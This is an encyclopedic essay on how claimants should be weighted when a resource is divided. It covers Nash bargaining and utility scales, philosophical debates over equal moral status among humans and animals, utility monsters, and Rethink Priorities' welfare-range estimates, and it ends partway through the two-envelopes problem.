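# Equal and unequal weights for agents in bargaining over resources

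## What is being weighted, and what a bargain is

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies parties who can all gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements. Moral philosophers have argued for much longer about who counts, and for how much. Both subjects bear on dividing a resource among several claimants, because whoever draws up the division must decide, openly or not, whether everyone affected counts equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem was Richard Braithwaite, who argued for a particular fair division in a 1954 lecture.

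In a simple case, an arbitrator has 100 units of a divisible good (grain, money, hours on a machine) to split between A and B. If both accept the arbitrator's split, each gets their share. If either refuses, both get nothing. Fifty each is the obvious answer and may well be the right one, but some of the usual reasons for it support a different split.

### The parts of a bargain

A *being* is an individual whose fate counts for its own sake. Some writers say *soul* instead. That word has a religious history, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) lists the belief that "our souls have equal worth" among the historical grounds for human equality. But *soul* can be used informally to mean a being without implying that belief.

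A *party* is whoever takes part in the bargain, and it is often not a single being. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which founded the modern theory, gives the examples of two nations trading and an employer negotiating with a union. In both cases, a single party represents many beings. A shell company can be a party even though it is not a being. In the case of the 100 units, each party, A and B, is a single being.

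A *proposal* is a suggested division, say 70 to A and 30 to B. *Utility* is a number that represents how much a party prefers one outcome to another. Nash took his version from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived the numbers from choices between gambles. Suppose a party is indifferent between 25 units for certain and a coin toss for 100 or nothing. Then the utility of 25 units is halfway between the utility of nothing and the utility of 100. Such choices determine the relative spacing of the numbers, but not the zero or the unit. If *u* describes a party's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

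Now let A get a utility of √x from x units, and let B get 2√x.

| Units received | A's utility (√x) | B's utility (2√x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The square root gives both parties diminishing returns, so each further unit adds less utility than the one before. A's first 25 units add 5 to A's utility, and the last 25 add about 1.3. B's gains shrink in the same proportion. Most goods work this way, which matters for any division because a unit usually benefits someone who has little more than it benefits a similar person who has a lot.

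The 2 in front of B's square root means that B gets twice the welfare from the same amount, so B is as well off with 25 units as A would be with all 100. The case resembles one that Sen (1979) used against utilitarianism in *Equality of What?*, in which a disabled person gets half the utility that a "pleasure-wizard" does from any given income. Sen recognized that someone who is worse off in total might still gain more from an extra unit, in which case even a utilitarian would give that person more. His objection therefore needs someone who both has less utility and gains less from an extra unit. A meets both conditions, because with the same amount as B, A has half B's utility and gains half as much from the next unit.

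B's choices could not reveal that B's welfare numbers are twice A's, because A and B would make the same choices among all gambles. For example, both are indifferent between 25 units for certain and a coin toss for 100 or nothing, since 5 is half of 10 for A and 10 is half of 20 for B. Comparing welfare between two lives requires some other kind of evidence. The example stipulates that the comparison is sound and that both columns measure welfare in the same unit.

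A further assumption in the example is that the 2 measures B's welfare, not B's importance. Sen separates these two uses of utility numbers. If utilities are scaled so that a point of utility means a point of moral importance, the numbers already include the judgement of importance, and adding them up only repeats it. The numbers in the example describe how much A and B get out of the good, so it is still an open question whether a point of B's welfare matters as much as a point of A's.

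With utilities in hand, the rest of the vocabulary follows quickly. The *feasible set* contains every pair of utilities that the parties could reach by some agreement, including wasteful ones. The *Pareto frontier* is its outer edge, where neither party can gain without the other losing. Here the frontier consists of the divisions that use up all 100 units. If A gets x and B gets y, with utilities a = √x and b = 2√y, then x + y = 100 becomes

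a² + b²/4 = 100,

a quarter of an ellipse running from (10, 0), where A has everything, to (0, 20), where B does.

A division of ten units each lies inside the frontier because it wastes 80 units. A coin toss for the whole pile also lies inside it. The toss gives A an expected utility of 5 and B one of 10, the same as they would get from 25 units each, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 25. A split of 99 to A and 1 to B is on the frontier, because efficiency in this sense rules out waste but not unfairness.

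The *disagreement point*, or fallback, is what each party gets if there is no agreement, here (0, 0). Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey of the field, stresses that any one party can bring about this point alone, while every agreement needs everyone's consent.

A *bargaining problem* consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point, and a *bargaining rule* picks one outcome for each such problem. The standard rules use no other information. As Kıbrıs notes, two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point count as the same problem and get the same solution, however different they are physically, and critics of the theory have objected to this. So whether a party is a child, an elephant or a pension fund, and how much moral weight it has, can affect the outcome only if someone writes it into the utilities,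 the disagreement point or the rule.

### Four meanings of "everyone counts equally"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) calls "equal" an incomplete predicate because things are equal only in some respect, which the word itself doesn't specify. When agents divide a resource, at least four things could be equal.

*Equal moral worth* means that equally strong interests of A and B matter equally. It is a claim about beings, not about how much of a resource each should get. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Dworkin distinguished treating people as equals, with equal concern and respect, from giving them equal treatment. In *Freer than others*, in the London Review of Books, Bernard Williams discusses one of Sen's favourite examples: the same food gives people different amounts of nutrition because they differ in body weight, age and health.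 An arbitrator who believes two castaways have equal moral worth therefore has good reason to give the larger one more biscuits. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree over whether the equality of persons entails equal amounts of some important good, is merely compatible with them, or even conflicts with them.

Giving A and B *equal weight in a sum* means adding their utilities, without multiplying either by anything, and choosing the division with the largest total. The total is largest when the last unit would add the same amount of utility to either party, since otherwise moving a unit would raise it. In Sen's case of the pleasure-wizard, this means giving the wizard more income than the disabled person, who is worse off both because they have less income and because they benefit less from each unit of it. The shares of income and the resulting levels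 of welfare are both unequal, even though the two utilities have the same weight.

Defenders of summing utilities have argued that equal worth simply amounts to this. Richard Hare, whom Sen quotes, held that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests leads to utilitarianism. Sen replies that the phrase could mean equalising the benefit each person would get from the next unit, or equalising how well each person's interests fare overall. In a simple division, the two would coincide if everybody had the same utility function, which Sen calls "egalitarianism by serendipity". Because people differ, the two readings lead to different divisions, and the words "equal weight" don't settle which is meant. This doesn't refute utilitarianism, but a utilitarian has to argue for the step from equal worth to adding up utilities and can't treat it as a matter of definition.

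*Equal bargaining weight* belongs to a different calculation, Nash's solution, which multiplies the parties' gains over the fallback and picks the division with the largest product. In the weighted version, each gain carries an exponent, which Kıbrıs interprets as the party's bargaining power. Equal bargaining weight means equal exponents, which do not guarantee equal shares. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. The tariff t ranges from 0 to 1, the Union's utility is 1 − t, and the candidate's is √t. With equal exponents, the product (1 − t)√t is largest at t = 1/3, so the Union gets two-thirds of the range and the candidate one-third. The candidate gets less because its utility curve flattens as the tariff rises, while the Union's is a straight line. This shape means the candidate is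 more risk-averse, and under Nash's solution a party does better when its opponent is more risk-averse.

Equal bargaining weight does not express equal worth either. Nash required that both parties get the same if a problem looks the same from both sides, and he explained this requirement as "equality of bargaining skill". When a widow sells a strip of land to a railway company, one can give the two parties equal exponents without claiming that the company's welfare, if it has any, matters as much as hers.

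*Equal shares* means 50 units each, whatever the units do for the people who receive them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a widely held presumption that everyone should get the same amount unless a relevant difference justifies another division, with the burden of proof on whoever wants the exception. It also reports Aristotle's distinction between numerical equality, in which each person receives the same quantity, and proportional equality, in which each person receives in proportion to what they are due. Believers in aristocracy can accept proportional equality. If they think B is due twice as much as A, they consider it just to give B twice as much. Proportional equality gives 50 units each only when A and B are due the same amount.

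But people can also arrive at equal shares without any view about each other's worth. In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) models two players who split a pie by each choosing how tough to be, where being tougher always raises the risk that the deal collapses. The only equilibrium (the only pair of choices where neither player would want to change their own) is an even split. Two smugglers who despise each other could split a stolen cargo evenly because each is afraid of losing everything. If one of them fears risk more, that one gets less.

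### Arbitrators and parties

Rasmusen's players have no arbitrator, which changes what a weight can be. Kıbrıs distinguishes two interpretations of a bargaining rule. In the first, which was Nash's own, the rule predicts what rational parties will agree to, and the test is how well it describes real negotiations. In the second, the rule prescribes an agreement, "very much like an arbitrator", and the test is whether it recommends good agreements.

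An arbitrator can choose weights on moral grounds. One who believes that A's welfare deserves extra consideration, perhaps because A gets so little out of each unit, can multiply A's utility before adding, or propose more for A. The parties can still veto the proposal. In the case of the 100 units the veto is weak, because refusal leaves the refuser with nothing, and a B who cares only about B's own share would rather take 20 units than none. The arbitrator can therefore choose from a wide range of divisions, though the range would be narrower if B had a better fallback.

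Parties who bargain for themselves have no reason to adopt the arbitrator's weights. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash derived a solution both from general properties that a solution ought to have and from a model of the negotiation itself. The model shows what drives the outcome when nobody arbitrates. In the version that Nash published in 1953, as Kıbrıs describes it, each party names the utility it wants. Both parties get their demands if these are compatible. Otherwise, both fall back to the disagreement point with some probability, and as that probability approaches 1, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution. In Ariel Rubinstein's later model, the parties alternate offers until one accepts, and the result depends on how patient they are. Neither model contains a term for moral worth, so B may agree that A's life matters as much as B's own and still hold out for more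 grain.

This is why the same number can have two unrelated meanings. A larger exponent on B's gain might reflect an arbitrator's judgement that B matters more, or just that B has more leverage. The arithmetic is identical. A weight estimated from how negotiations actually end is evidence about the parties' leverage, but it can't establish how much each party matters.

An arbitrator also relies on the parties to report their utilities, and what they report affects what they get. In Kıbrıs's tariff case, when the Union reports 1 − t, a candidate country that truthfully reports √t gets a tariff of one-third, while one that pretends to be indifferent to risk by reporting t gets one-half. The Union gains nothing under Nash's rule by doubling its reported utility, because that rule ignores the unit of each party's scale. The unit does matter under a rule that maximises the sum of utilities, so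 if B's 2√x were only B's own account of B's welfare, B would have an incentive to exaggerate.

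## Whether all beings have equal moral worth

Even if both parties report honestly and their reports are comparable, the arbitrator must still decide whether a point of one being's welfare matters as much as a point of another's. Philosophers treat this as a question of *moral status*, which is how much a being's interests count compared with another being's equally strong interests. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, distinguishes this status from merit by separating the worth people have without earning it from the worth they earn through their conduct. For example, a nurse may deserve more admiration than a thief even though their toothaches count the same.

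Most people believe that all humans have equal status and that other animals have less, but it is hard to find a reason that supports both beliefs. In *Challenges to Human Equality*, McMahan (2008) divides this difficulty into two problems. The "separation problem" is to find a morally important difference between all humans and all other animals. The "equality problem" is to explain how all humans can be equals when their abilities differ so much.

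### Dignity and the range property

The best-known case for equality among persons comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which distinguishes price from dignity. Something has a price if an equivalent could replace it, as one sack of grain can replace another, and has dignity if nothing could. Kant thought that rational beings have dignity because they are autonomous. Arneson describes this autonomy as the capacities to set goals for oneself and to govern one's choices by what morality requires.

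In a passage that Arneson quotes, Kant recalls despising ignorant people until Rousseau "set me straight". His mature view is that a labourer and a scholar face the same moral demands and can both act on them. The scholar may choose more elaborate goals, but the labourer is just as free to choose. Dignity of this kind has no degrees, so one person can't count for 0.8 of another. It also has no price, and this limits what an arbitrator may trade. The arbitrator can divide grain, which has a price, but gains to others never fully make up for the loss of one person.

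John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), conceded that the relevant abilities vary but argued that equality can rest on them anyway. He relied on what he called a *range property*, a property that everything within a certain range has equally. For example, some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Rawls's range property for humans is moral personality, the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good (a view of what is worth pursuing in life). Whoever has both capacities to some minimum degree has a claim to equal justice, and having more of either doesn't strengthen the claim.

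Jeremy Waldron develops the idea in *One Another's Equals* (2017), using a state boundary among other examples. Hoboken is on the edge of New Jersey, across the river from New York, while Princeton is well inside. Both are equally in New Jersey, so the state's laws apply equally in both, regardless of their distance from the border. Waldron also separates the claim that there are no ranks among humans from the further claim that humans rank above other animals, so someone could accept human equality and remain undecided about animals.

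### Equal consideration of interests

In *All Animals Are Equal*, Peter Singer treats equality as a rule about how to act, under which equally strong interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. As a factual claim about abilities, equality would be false, since he points out that humans differ in intellect, benevolence and even their capacity for pleasure and pain.

According to the argument, discounting a pain because of the sufferer's species is like a racist discounting it because of skin colour, since neither in itself affects how much the pain hurts. Someone might reply that humans have an ability that animals lack. Francis and Norman (1978), in *Some animals are more equal than others*, quote Singer's answer that a characteristic no human lacks must be "some lowest common denominator", which some animals will have too. For Singer, the only requirement for having interests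 is the capacity for experience. A stone has no interests because nothing can go well or badly for it.

Arneson imagines an arbitrator who must let either a child or a young rat have a toothache. The rat's toothache would be slightly worse, so Singer's principle implies that the child should have the toothache. Most people would reject this, but Singer regards common sense as a poor guide.

In other cases the principle favours the child, who can learn arithmetic and so has an interest in schooling that a rat lacks. By the same reasoning, a genius may have richer interests than an average person, which Arneson thinks brings back some of the elitism that Singer wanted to avoid. How much elitism returns depends on what welfare is. If welfare is only pleasure, and pleasures differ only in magnitude, equally large pleasures count the same in a genius and a rat. If the highest intellectual achievements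 outweigh everything else, most people's interests count for very little compared with the genius's.

### Degrees of status

Shelly Kagan calls Singer's position *unitarianism*, because it recognises only one kind of moral status, and argues against it in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He still describes the way people now treat animals as "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". Kagan distinguishes *standing*, which a being has if it counts at all in its own right, from *status*, which can vary among the beings that count (see Brouwer and van der Deijl's 2020 review of the book, *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*).

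Kagan thinks that agency, meaning having preferences and acting on them, is enough for moral standing. Agency comes in degrees. A person, unlike a fish, can plan for decades. If having some agency makes a being count, we would expect having more to make it count more, unless there is a reason why not. Kagan also describes a case in which a person and an animal both need help and have the same amount of welfare at stake. He is inclined to help the person, and a unitarian can't justify that choice by saying the person has more to lose.

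It is hard to imagine a person and a mouse having equal stakes. A toothache also spoils a person's work and conversation, so someone who favours the person may be responding to a larger loss.

Brouwer and van der Deijl also object that Kagan counts the same capacities twice. A person's mental abilities make death a greater loss for them than for a mouse, and Kagan then gives that loss extra weight because of the same abilities. In other cases the abilities seem irrelevant. If a villain forces someone to divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, and neither will remember it, the human's ability to appreciate fine art doesn't seem to matter. Kagan could answer that status measures the importance of a loss and not its size, so he counts nothing twice. That answer is coherent, but he would still need to show why importance rises with ability.

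Mixed views hold that moral worth varies among animals but is equal among persons. Arneson sketches a simple one called Threshold Utilitarianism, in which beings above some level of cognitive ability get extra weight. A small child's pleasure in a sweet then matters more than a monkey's identical pleasure. In McMahan's version, from *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), how wrong it is to kill a being below a "threshold of respect" depends on the strength of its interest in continuing to live. Above the threshold, all wrongful killings of innocent people are equally wrong, whatever the victim's age, intelligence or temperament. This fits many people's belief that killing a chimpanzee is worse than killing a lizard but killing a genius is no worse than killing anyone else.

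### The threshold problem

Rawls and McMahan both have to explain why an ability matters enormously up to some level and then stops mattering. Arneson compares this to a theory in which height determines moral status and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. If being taller is better, why doesn't someone seven feet tall rank above someone barely over six feet? Philosophers call this the variations objection (Floris 2023, *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*).

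One could defend equal moral worth by basing it on a property that has no degrees. Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other beings in having second-order volitions, meaning that they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A being either has these or doesn't. But Arneson imagines a kind of deer that, when in heat, briefly wills that its desire to graze would go away, and otherwise lives like any other deer. Having this second-order volition doesn't make the deer a person.

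Arneson raises the same problem for Kant. Imagine a creature that sets itself a goal only three times in its life, each time to have lunch. It can set goals, but people respect persons for their ability to choose sensible goals at a reasonable pace while weighing complicated reasons, and that ability varies. A Kantian could instead base equal worth on the ability to follow one's conscience, or just to try to. Arneson replies that genes and upbringing make people differ in these abilities too.

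A better defence of the range property gives a reason to ignore differences within the range, just as the purpose of a legal system gives a reason to ignore how far a town is from the border. People who respect each other don't grade each other's minds before deciding whose pain counts. An official who did so would insult the citizens, even if the grades were accurate. This is a strong reason for officials to treat persons alike, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why persons are equals in the first place. Testing a mouse's memory doesn't insult the mouse, and grading citizens seems to insult them only if they already have equal status.

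Even if differences above the threshold don't matter, someone has to say where the threshold is. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* lists Rawls and Waldron among the many philosophers who answer that it is merely vague. A threshold is vague if some cases are clear and others have no definite answer. It is arbitrary if there is no sufficient reason to set it at one level instead of a slightly higher or lower one. An arbitrator can handle vagueness by treating borderline beings cautiously, but the theory itself has to change if the threshold is arbitrary.

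Suppose cognitive ability runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold for persons is 50. A mouse has 5, an ape 49, a young child 51, an ordinary adult 70 and a genius 95. Everyone above the threshold has a moral status of 1, while the mouse has 0.01. If most of the rise in status happens at the threshold, the two points of ability between the ape and the child add almost all of the child's status, while the 25 points between the adult and the genius add none. If the rise is gradual instead, the ape's status is already close to 1, and a defender of the threshold has to explain why each point of ability adds status up to 50 but not beyond.

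*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that thresholds are arbitrary, so crossing one can change a being's status only moderately. Any large gap in status would then have to come from a large gap in ability. On this view, there is no principled way to hold both that persons are equals and that they rank far above other animals.

McMahan concedes much of this. When Tim Mulgan called the combination of gradual abilities and sharp moral boundaries "essentially unstable", McMahan agreed that Mulgan was "obviously right". McMahan lists seven challenges to his own account. One is that children develop gradually, so it is implausible that a child suddenly becomes everyone's moral equal. Another compares death with unconsciousness. Making someone unconscious for a year is worse than doing so for a day, because it takes away more conscious life. Killing a 20-year-old usually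 takes away far more conscious life than killing a 90-year-old, but on his account the two killings are equally wrong. McMahan considers adding a second threshold, which would create an intermediate status. That would make the change less abrupt for children and apes, but it wouldn't help with variation among adults.

Kagan doesn't have to defend a threshold, but his theory seems to rank ordinary adults, because they differ in the capacities that he thinks determine status. He replies that the differences may be too small to affect how people treat each other. He also argues that people know too little and lack the motivation to apply fine distinctions, so in practice they should use only a few levels of status, perhaps four, five or six. Ordinary adults would presumably all be on the same level.

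This reply works better as policy than as an account of equality. A practical rule, like a speed limit, can have somewhat arbitrary steps without much harm, so the threshold problem has less force against it. But small differences can still decide a tie. If two patients need the same dose equally, and one has a status of 1 and the other 0.99, the second patient loses every time unless the arbitrator rounds the numbers. The case for rounding depends partly on ignorance, so it would weaken as measurement improved. Arneson has a similar doubt about purely practical defences of equality. The law gives people with dementia equal protection even though their reduced abilities are fairly certain, which suggests that people don't value equality only as a safeguard against error.

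### Humans with severe cognitive disabilities

Some humans have never had mental abilities beyond those of certain animals and have no prospect of developing them. If moral status depends on mental ability, these humans seem to have the same status as those animals. Rawls acknowledged this problem and set it aside. Under Singer's principle, these humans' pain counts as much as anyone's, but so does the animals' pain.

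Rahul Kumar thinks that a human who will never reason still has equal status, because they belong to a species whose members normally reason. McMahan asks how the nature of some individuals could determine how we should treat others who lack it. A defender might answer that every human has a rational nature in their genes, even if something prevents it from developing. McMahan then compares two children with equally severe disabilities. One had normal genes for brain growth, but something blocked their action. The other lacked some of those genes. Only the first was ever on course to become rational, so on this defence only the first would be our equal, even if the second had somewhat greater abilities. It is hard to believe that equal status depends on the cause of the disability.

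Kagan thinks that a severely disabled human has a higher status than an animal with the same abilities because the human would have become a person if things had gone differently. He calls this property *modal personhood*. Brouwer and van der Deijl accept that appealing to it blocks the objection, but suspect that doing so concedes more to human favouritism than most animal ethicists would like. It is also unclear why modal personhood should make a disabled human's status fully equal to that of other humans.

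Robert Nozick suggested that members of a species might be allowed to favour their own kind, as people favour their families. Arneson replies that equal human status would require an obligation to do so, not just a permission. Against such an obligation, he imagines a Martian who would rather save ten ordinary humans than one Martian with dementia, but who reconsiders because morality supposedly demands loyalty to Martians. Partiality is also an odd principle for an arbitrator, whose job is to be impartial.

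McMahan concludes that the separation problem has no solution. Arneson finds no satisfactory answer either. He thinks utilitarianism has a real but not decisive advantage, because it doesn't need a line between persons and other beings.

### Equality and the welfare of mice

In *Of Mice and Men* (2005), Peter Vallentyne raised a difficulty with extending equality to animals. Egalitarians about welfare think it is bad when some beings are worse off than others. Most animals are worse off than most humans, so if equality applies to animals, humans should transfer a great deal to them. Vallentyne called this the "Problematic Conclusion", according to *If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog.

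Kagan uses a similar argument against unitarianism. He applies it to equality and to three other principles: giving priority to the worse off, bringing everyone up to a sufficient level, and giving beings what they deserve. He finds it absurd that morality might require people to leave expensive cheeses around for mice. A utilitarian who only adds up welfare can accept equal status and avoid this argument, because being worse off doesn't by itself give a mouse a stronger claim.

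Vallentyne's own remedy is to equalise *fortune*, which is welfare relative to a being's cognitive capacities. Suppose a mouse has 9 of a possible 10 points of welfare, and a person has 40 of a possible 100. The mouse has less welfare, but if fortune is the fraction achieved, the mouse is at 90% and the person at 40%, so the person has the stronger claim. Practical Ethics points out a problem with applying the same reasoning to humans. A person with a severe cognitive disability could have very little welfare and still be "fortunate" because little more was possible.

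Arneson makes a related objection to an earlier proposal of McMahan's, which measured misfortune by how far someone falls short of their potential. He describes a society of three people. One is poor and has little intelligence or charm. Another is poor but intelligent and charming. The third is rich and was exceptionally gifted until an accident left her with ordinary gifts and prospects as good as the second person's. She has the largest shortfall, so the other two would have to pay to compensate her, which Arneson calls "crazy". Measuring welfare against potential is plausible when comparing a human with a rhinoceros, since being unable to enjoy opera is no misfortune for a rhinoceros, but among humans it favours the talented.

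Kagan's remedy is to adjust for status, so that an animal's low welfare generates a weaker claim. Brouwer and van der Deijl argue that unitarians don't need this adjustment. In their example, $10 can buy either a malaria net for a person or a piece of cheese for a mouse. Suppose, for illustration, that the net adds 10 points of welfare and the cheese adds 1. Even if the mouse is much worse off, the net is the better purchase unless a point for the mouse matters more than ten times as much as a point for the person. They add that people often don't know how to improve a wild mouse's life. They admit that their reply may not work for the principle of bringing everyone up to a sufficient level.

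The blog post accepts large transfers and denies that a theory is worse for being demanding. But the case for enormous transfers to mice depends on strong priority for the worse off and on effective ways to help, and equal status alone implies neither. Stopping harm to farmed animals is much easier, and Brouwer and van der Deijl don't consider it too much to ask.

### Two beings who need the same unit

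Suppose an arbitrator has one dose of painkiller, too small to be worth splitting. Two beings are in equal pain, the dose would help either one equally, and they are equally well off in every other way.

| View | Two adults of unequal ability | An adult and a dog | A severely disabled human and a dog of similar ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant, Rawls and Waldron | Toss a coin | The adult | Depends on whether the human counts as a person |
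| Singer | Toss a coin | Toss a coin | Toss a coin |
| Kagan | In theory, the adult with higher status; in practice, toss a coin | The adult | The human, because of modal personhood |
| McMahan's mixed view | Toss a coin | The adult, if the view extends to pain relief | Toss a coin |

When there is no reason to prefer either being, a coin toss gives each the same chance. McMahan's row includes an "if" because his view is mainly about killing. A strong rule against sacrificing a person to benefit others doesn't by itself imply that a person's headache should take priority over a dog's.

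The views also differ if the dog's pain is slightly worse than the adult's. The dog gets the dose under Singer's principle, but under Kagan's hierarchy the outcome depends on the gap in status. If the dog's status were half the adult's, the dog would get the dose only if it would gain more than twice as much relief as the adult.

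## Equal worth with unequal capacity for welfare

The dose of painkiller would help either being equally, but most resources help some beings more than others. An arbitrator who weights welfare equally for every being will give each unit of a resource to whichever being gains the most welfare from it, so beings of equal worth can end up with very unequal shares.

In the 100-unit case, A gets √x welfare from x units and B gets 2√x. Total welfare is largest when A has 20 units and B has 80. If B got k√x instead, the total would be largest when B had k² times as many units as A. A would then have about one unit if k were 10 and about a hundredth of a unit if k were 100, even though a point of A's welfare would still count as much as a point of B's.

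A keeps something because the first small amounts are worth so much to A. Even if B gained 2 points from every unit, however many B already had, A would keep a sixteenth of a unit. Robert Nozick imagined a being that would take even that. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) quotes his 1974 passage about "utility monsters", who gain far more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose. Utilitarianism then seems to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to the monster, which Nozick thought unacceptable.

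Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. If nobody can imagine the utility monster's life, horror at the sacrifice may be weak evidence against utilitarianism, since people may be picturing something more like a greedy human. But Parfit also argued that a huge population can have a similar effect on total welfare, and a huge population is easy to imagine.

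Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem, because a monster could have the strongest claim to state aid or scarce natural resources even if nobody may take what others already own. Humans may already be in the monster's position relative to simpler animals, if human pleasures and pains are much more intense than theirs.

### Estimating the capacities of animals

People often act on comparisons of this kind without stating them. Faria (2024), reviewing Tatjana Višak's book *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, mentions the animals that people neglect in floods and wildfires. To assess such habits, she writes, we must first work out whether species differ in their capacity for welfare.

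Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, tried to quantify differences in capacity for welfare for 11 farmed species. It defines an individual's *welfare range* as the distance between the best and worst states the individual can be in at a given time. Multiplying this range by lifespan gives capacity for welfare. The researchers assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. Like Singer, they also assumed unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally whatever the species. On these assumptions, chickens can count for less only because their experiences are less intense or their lives are shorter.

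There is no agreed way to measure how intense an animal's pain is, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. They started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for. Pain might represent a threat in a way that moves the animal to act, let it compare different options on a single scale, or help it learn what to avoid. Each theory suggests abilities that might go with more intense experience. The researchers searched the literature for evidence of over 100 such proxies, including reversal learning, in which an animal abandons a response that used to bring a reward and switches to another. They generally scored each proxy as present or absent, turned the scores into welfare ranges using several models, and combined the models by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain quantities and records the spread of results.

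The researchers then adjusted the ranges for the rate of experience, because some animals can see a faster flicker than humans can, which might mean that they have more experience per second. They put the chance of morally relevant differences in this rate at about 70%, and the chance that flicker perception roughly tracks those differences at about 40%. Finally, they discounted each range for the chance that the species feels nothing.

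| Species (human = 1) | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The ranges leave out lifespan, so the median for chickens doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. An animal that has half a human's range and lives for 10 years, against a human's 80, has a sixteenth of a human's capacity for welfare. But lifespan rarely matters to funders' choices, which usually involve improving existing lives or preventing animals from coming into existence.

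In an illustration by Rethink Priorities, moving hens from cages to a cage-free system lifts them from halfway down the negative half of their welfare range to a quarter of the way down. If a hen's range is a tenth of a human's, each hen gains the equivalent of 0.025 years of healthy human life per year, so it takes 40 hens to gain one such year. At the published median estimate of a hen's range, it takes about 12 hens. At the 5th percentile it takes 2,000, and at the 95th fewer than five. The calculation assumes that the worst state is as far below zero as the best is above it. If nine-tenths of a hen's range lay below zero, the same reform would be worth 1.8 times as much.

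The researchers call their estimates placeholders. They are 65% confident that, if hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, the welfare ranges of humans and the vertebrates they studied are within a factor of ten of each other. They think dropping hedonism might cut the animals' figures by about two-thirds, but not by much more. A two-thirds cut would lower the median for chickens to about 0.11.

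The ranking puts bees above salmon, which the researchers themselves find implausible, but they saw no principled way to correct it. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table*, an overview of the literature review, reports that many of the least-known traits are emotional ones, which matter most under hedonism. It also reports that researchers rarely have evidence that an animal lacks a trait. The scoring counts unknown traits against an animal, but the shortage of negative findings probably still makes the estimates too high. The researchers agree that this is a good objection but don't know how much to discount the estimates for it.

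*Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* adds that the choice of models and proxies, their weights and the probabilities of sentience all involved subjective judgement. Some of these choices make little difference. In *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, including neuron counts moves the median for chickens only from 0.332 to 0.327. This is limited reassurance, because the other models rely on much the same list of proxies, so a mistake in the list could shift them all in the same direction.

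Many people initially think that estimates of animals' welfare ranges are far too high. In *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer responds by imagining a more extreme finding, that chickens and humans have the same welfare range. Some would reject this finding because, combined with utilitarianism, it would probably direct a huge share of resources to animals. Fischer thinks they are blaming the wrong premise, just as it would be wrong to deny that people die of preventable diseases because admitting it might create demanding duties.

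Others just can't believe that a hen could suffer as intensely as a person. Fischer replies that nobody has been able to check this intuition against the facts, and that it is open to bias. He cites an experiment in which Bratanova and colleagues described a marsupial from Papua New Guinea and told some participants that people hunt it for food. Those participants judged it less capable of suffering than the control group did.

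He also warns against confusing variety with intensity. A person can grieve in ways that a hen presumably can't, but a broken limb may hurt more than grief at any given moment. Greater intelligence might only add finer distinctions. One animal could tell apart 99 grades of pain below the worst and another only 3, while the worst is equally bad for both. Hens might need stronger pain than humans do, because they can't reason about how to avoid the next injury.

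This is a good answer to incredulity, but the estimates are still no more reliable than the proxies behind them. If intuitions about hens are worthless, they support neither a narrow gap nor a wide one. The estimates would also miss any difference in intensity that none of the proxies tracks.

The project's 2024 book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, keeps the basic method. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer still holds that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than human pain, and he expects the numbers to change as research progresses. In 2025 Rethink Priorities developed a Digital Consciousness Model, which combines theories of consciousness to assess whether AI systems might matter morally. Other researchers are adding animals to cost-benefit analysis, a literature Dusel (2025) calls small but growing.

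### The two-envelopes problem

An arbitrator might average over uncertainty this wide, but the result depends on whose welfare is used as the unit. Suppose a chicken's weight relative to a human's is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1.

| Unit | If a chicken matters a hundredth as much | If a chicken matters equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human = 1 | Chicken = 0.01 | Chicken = 1 | Chicken = 0.505 |
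| Chicken = 1 | Human = 100 | Human = 1 | Human = 50.5 |

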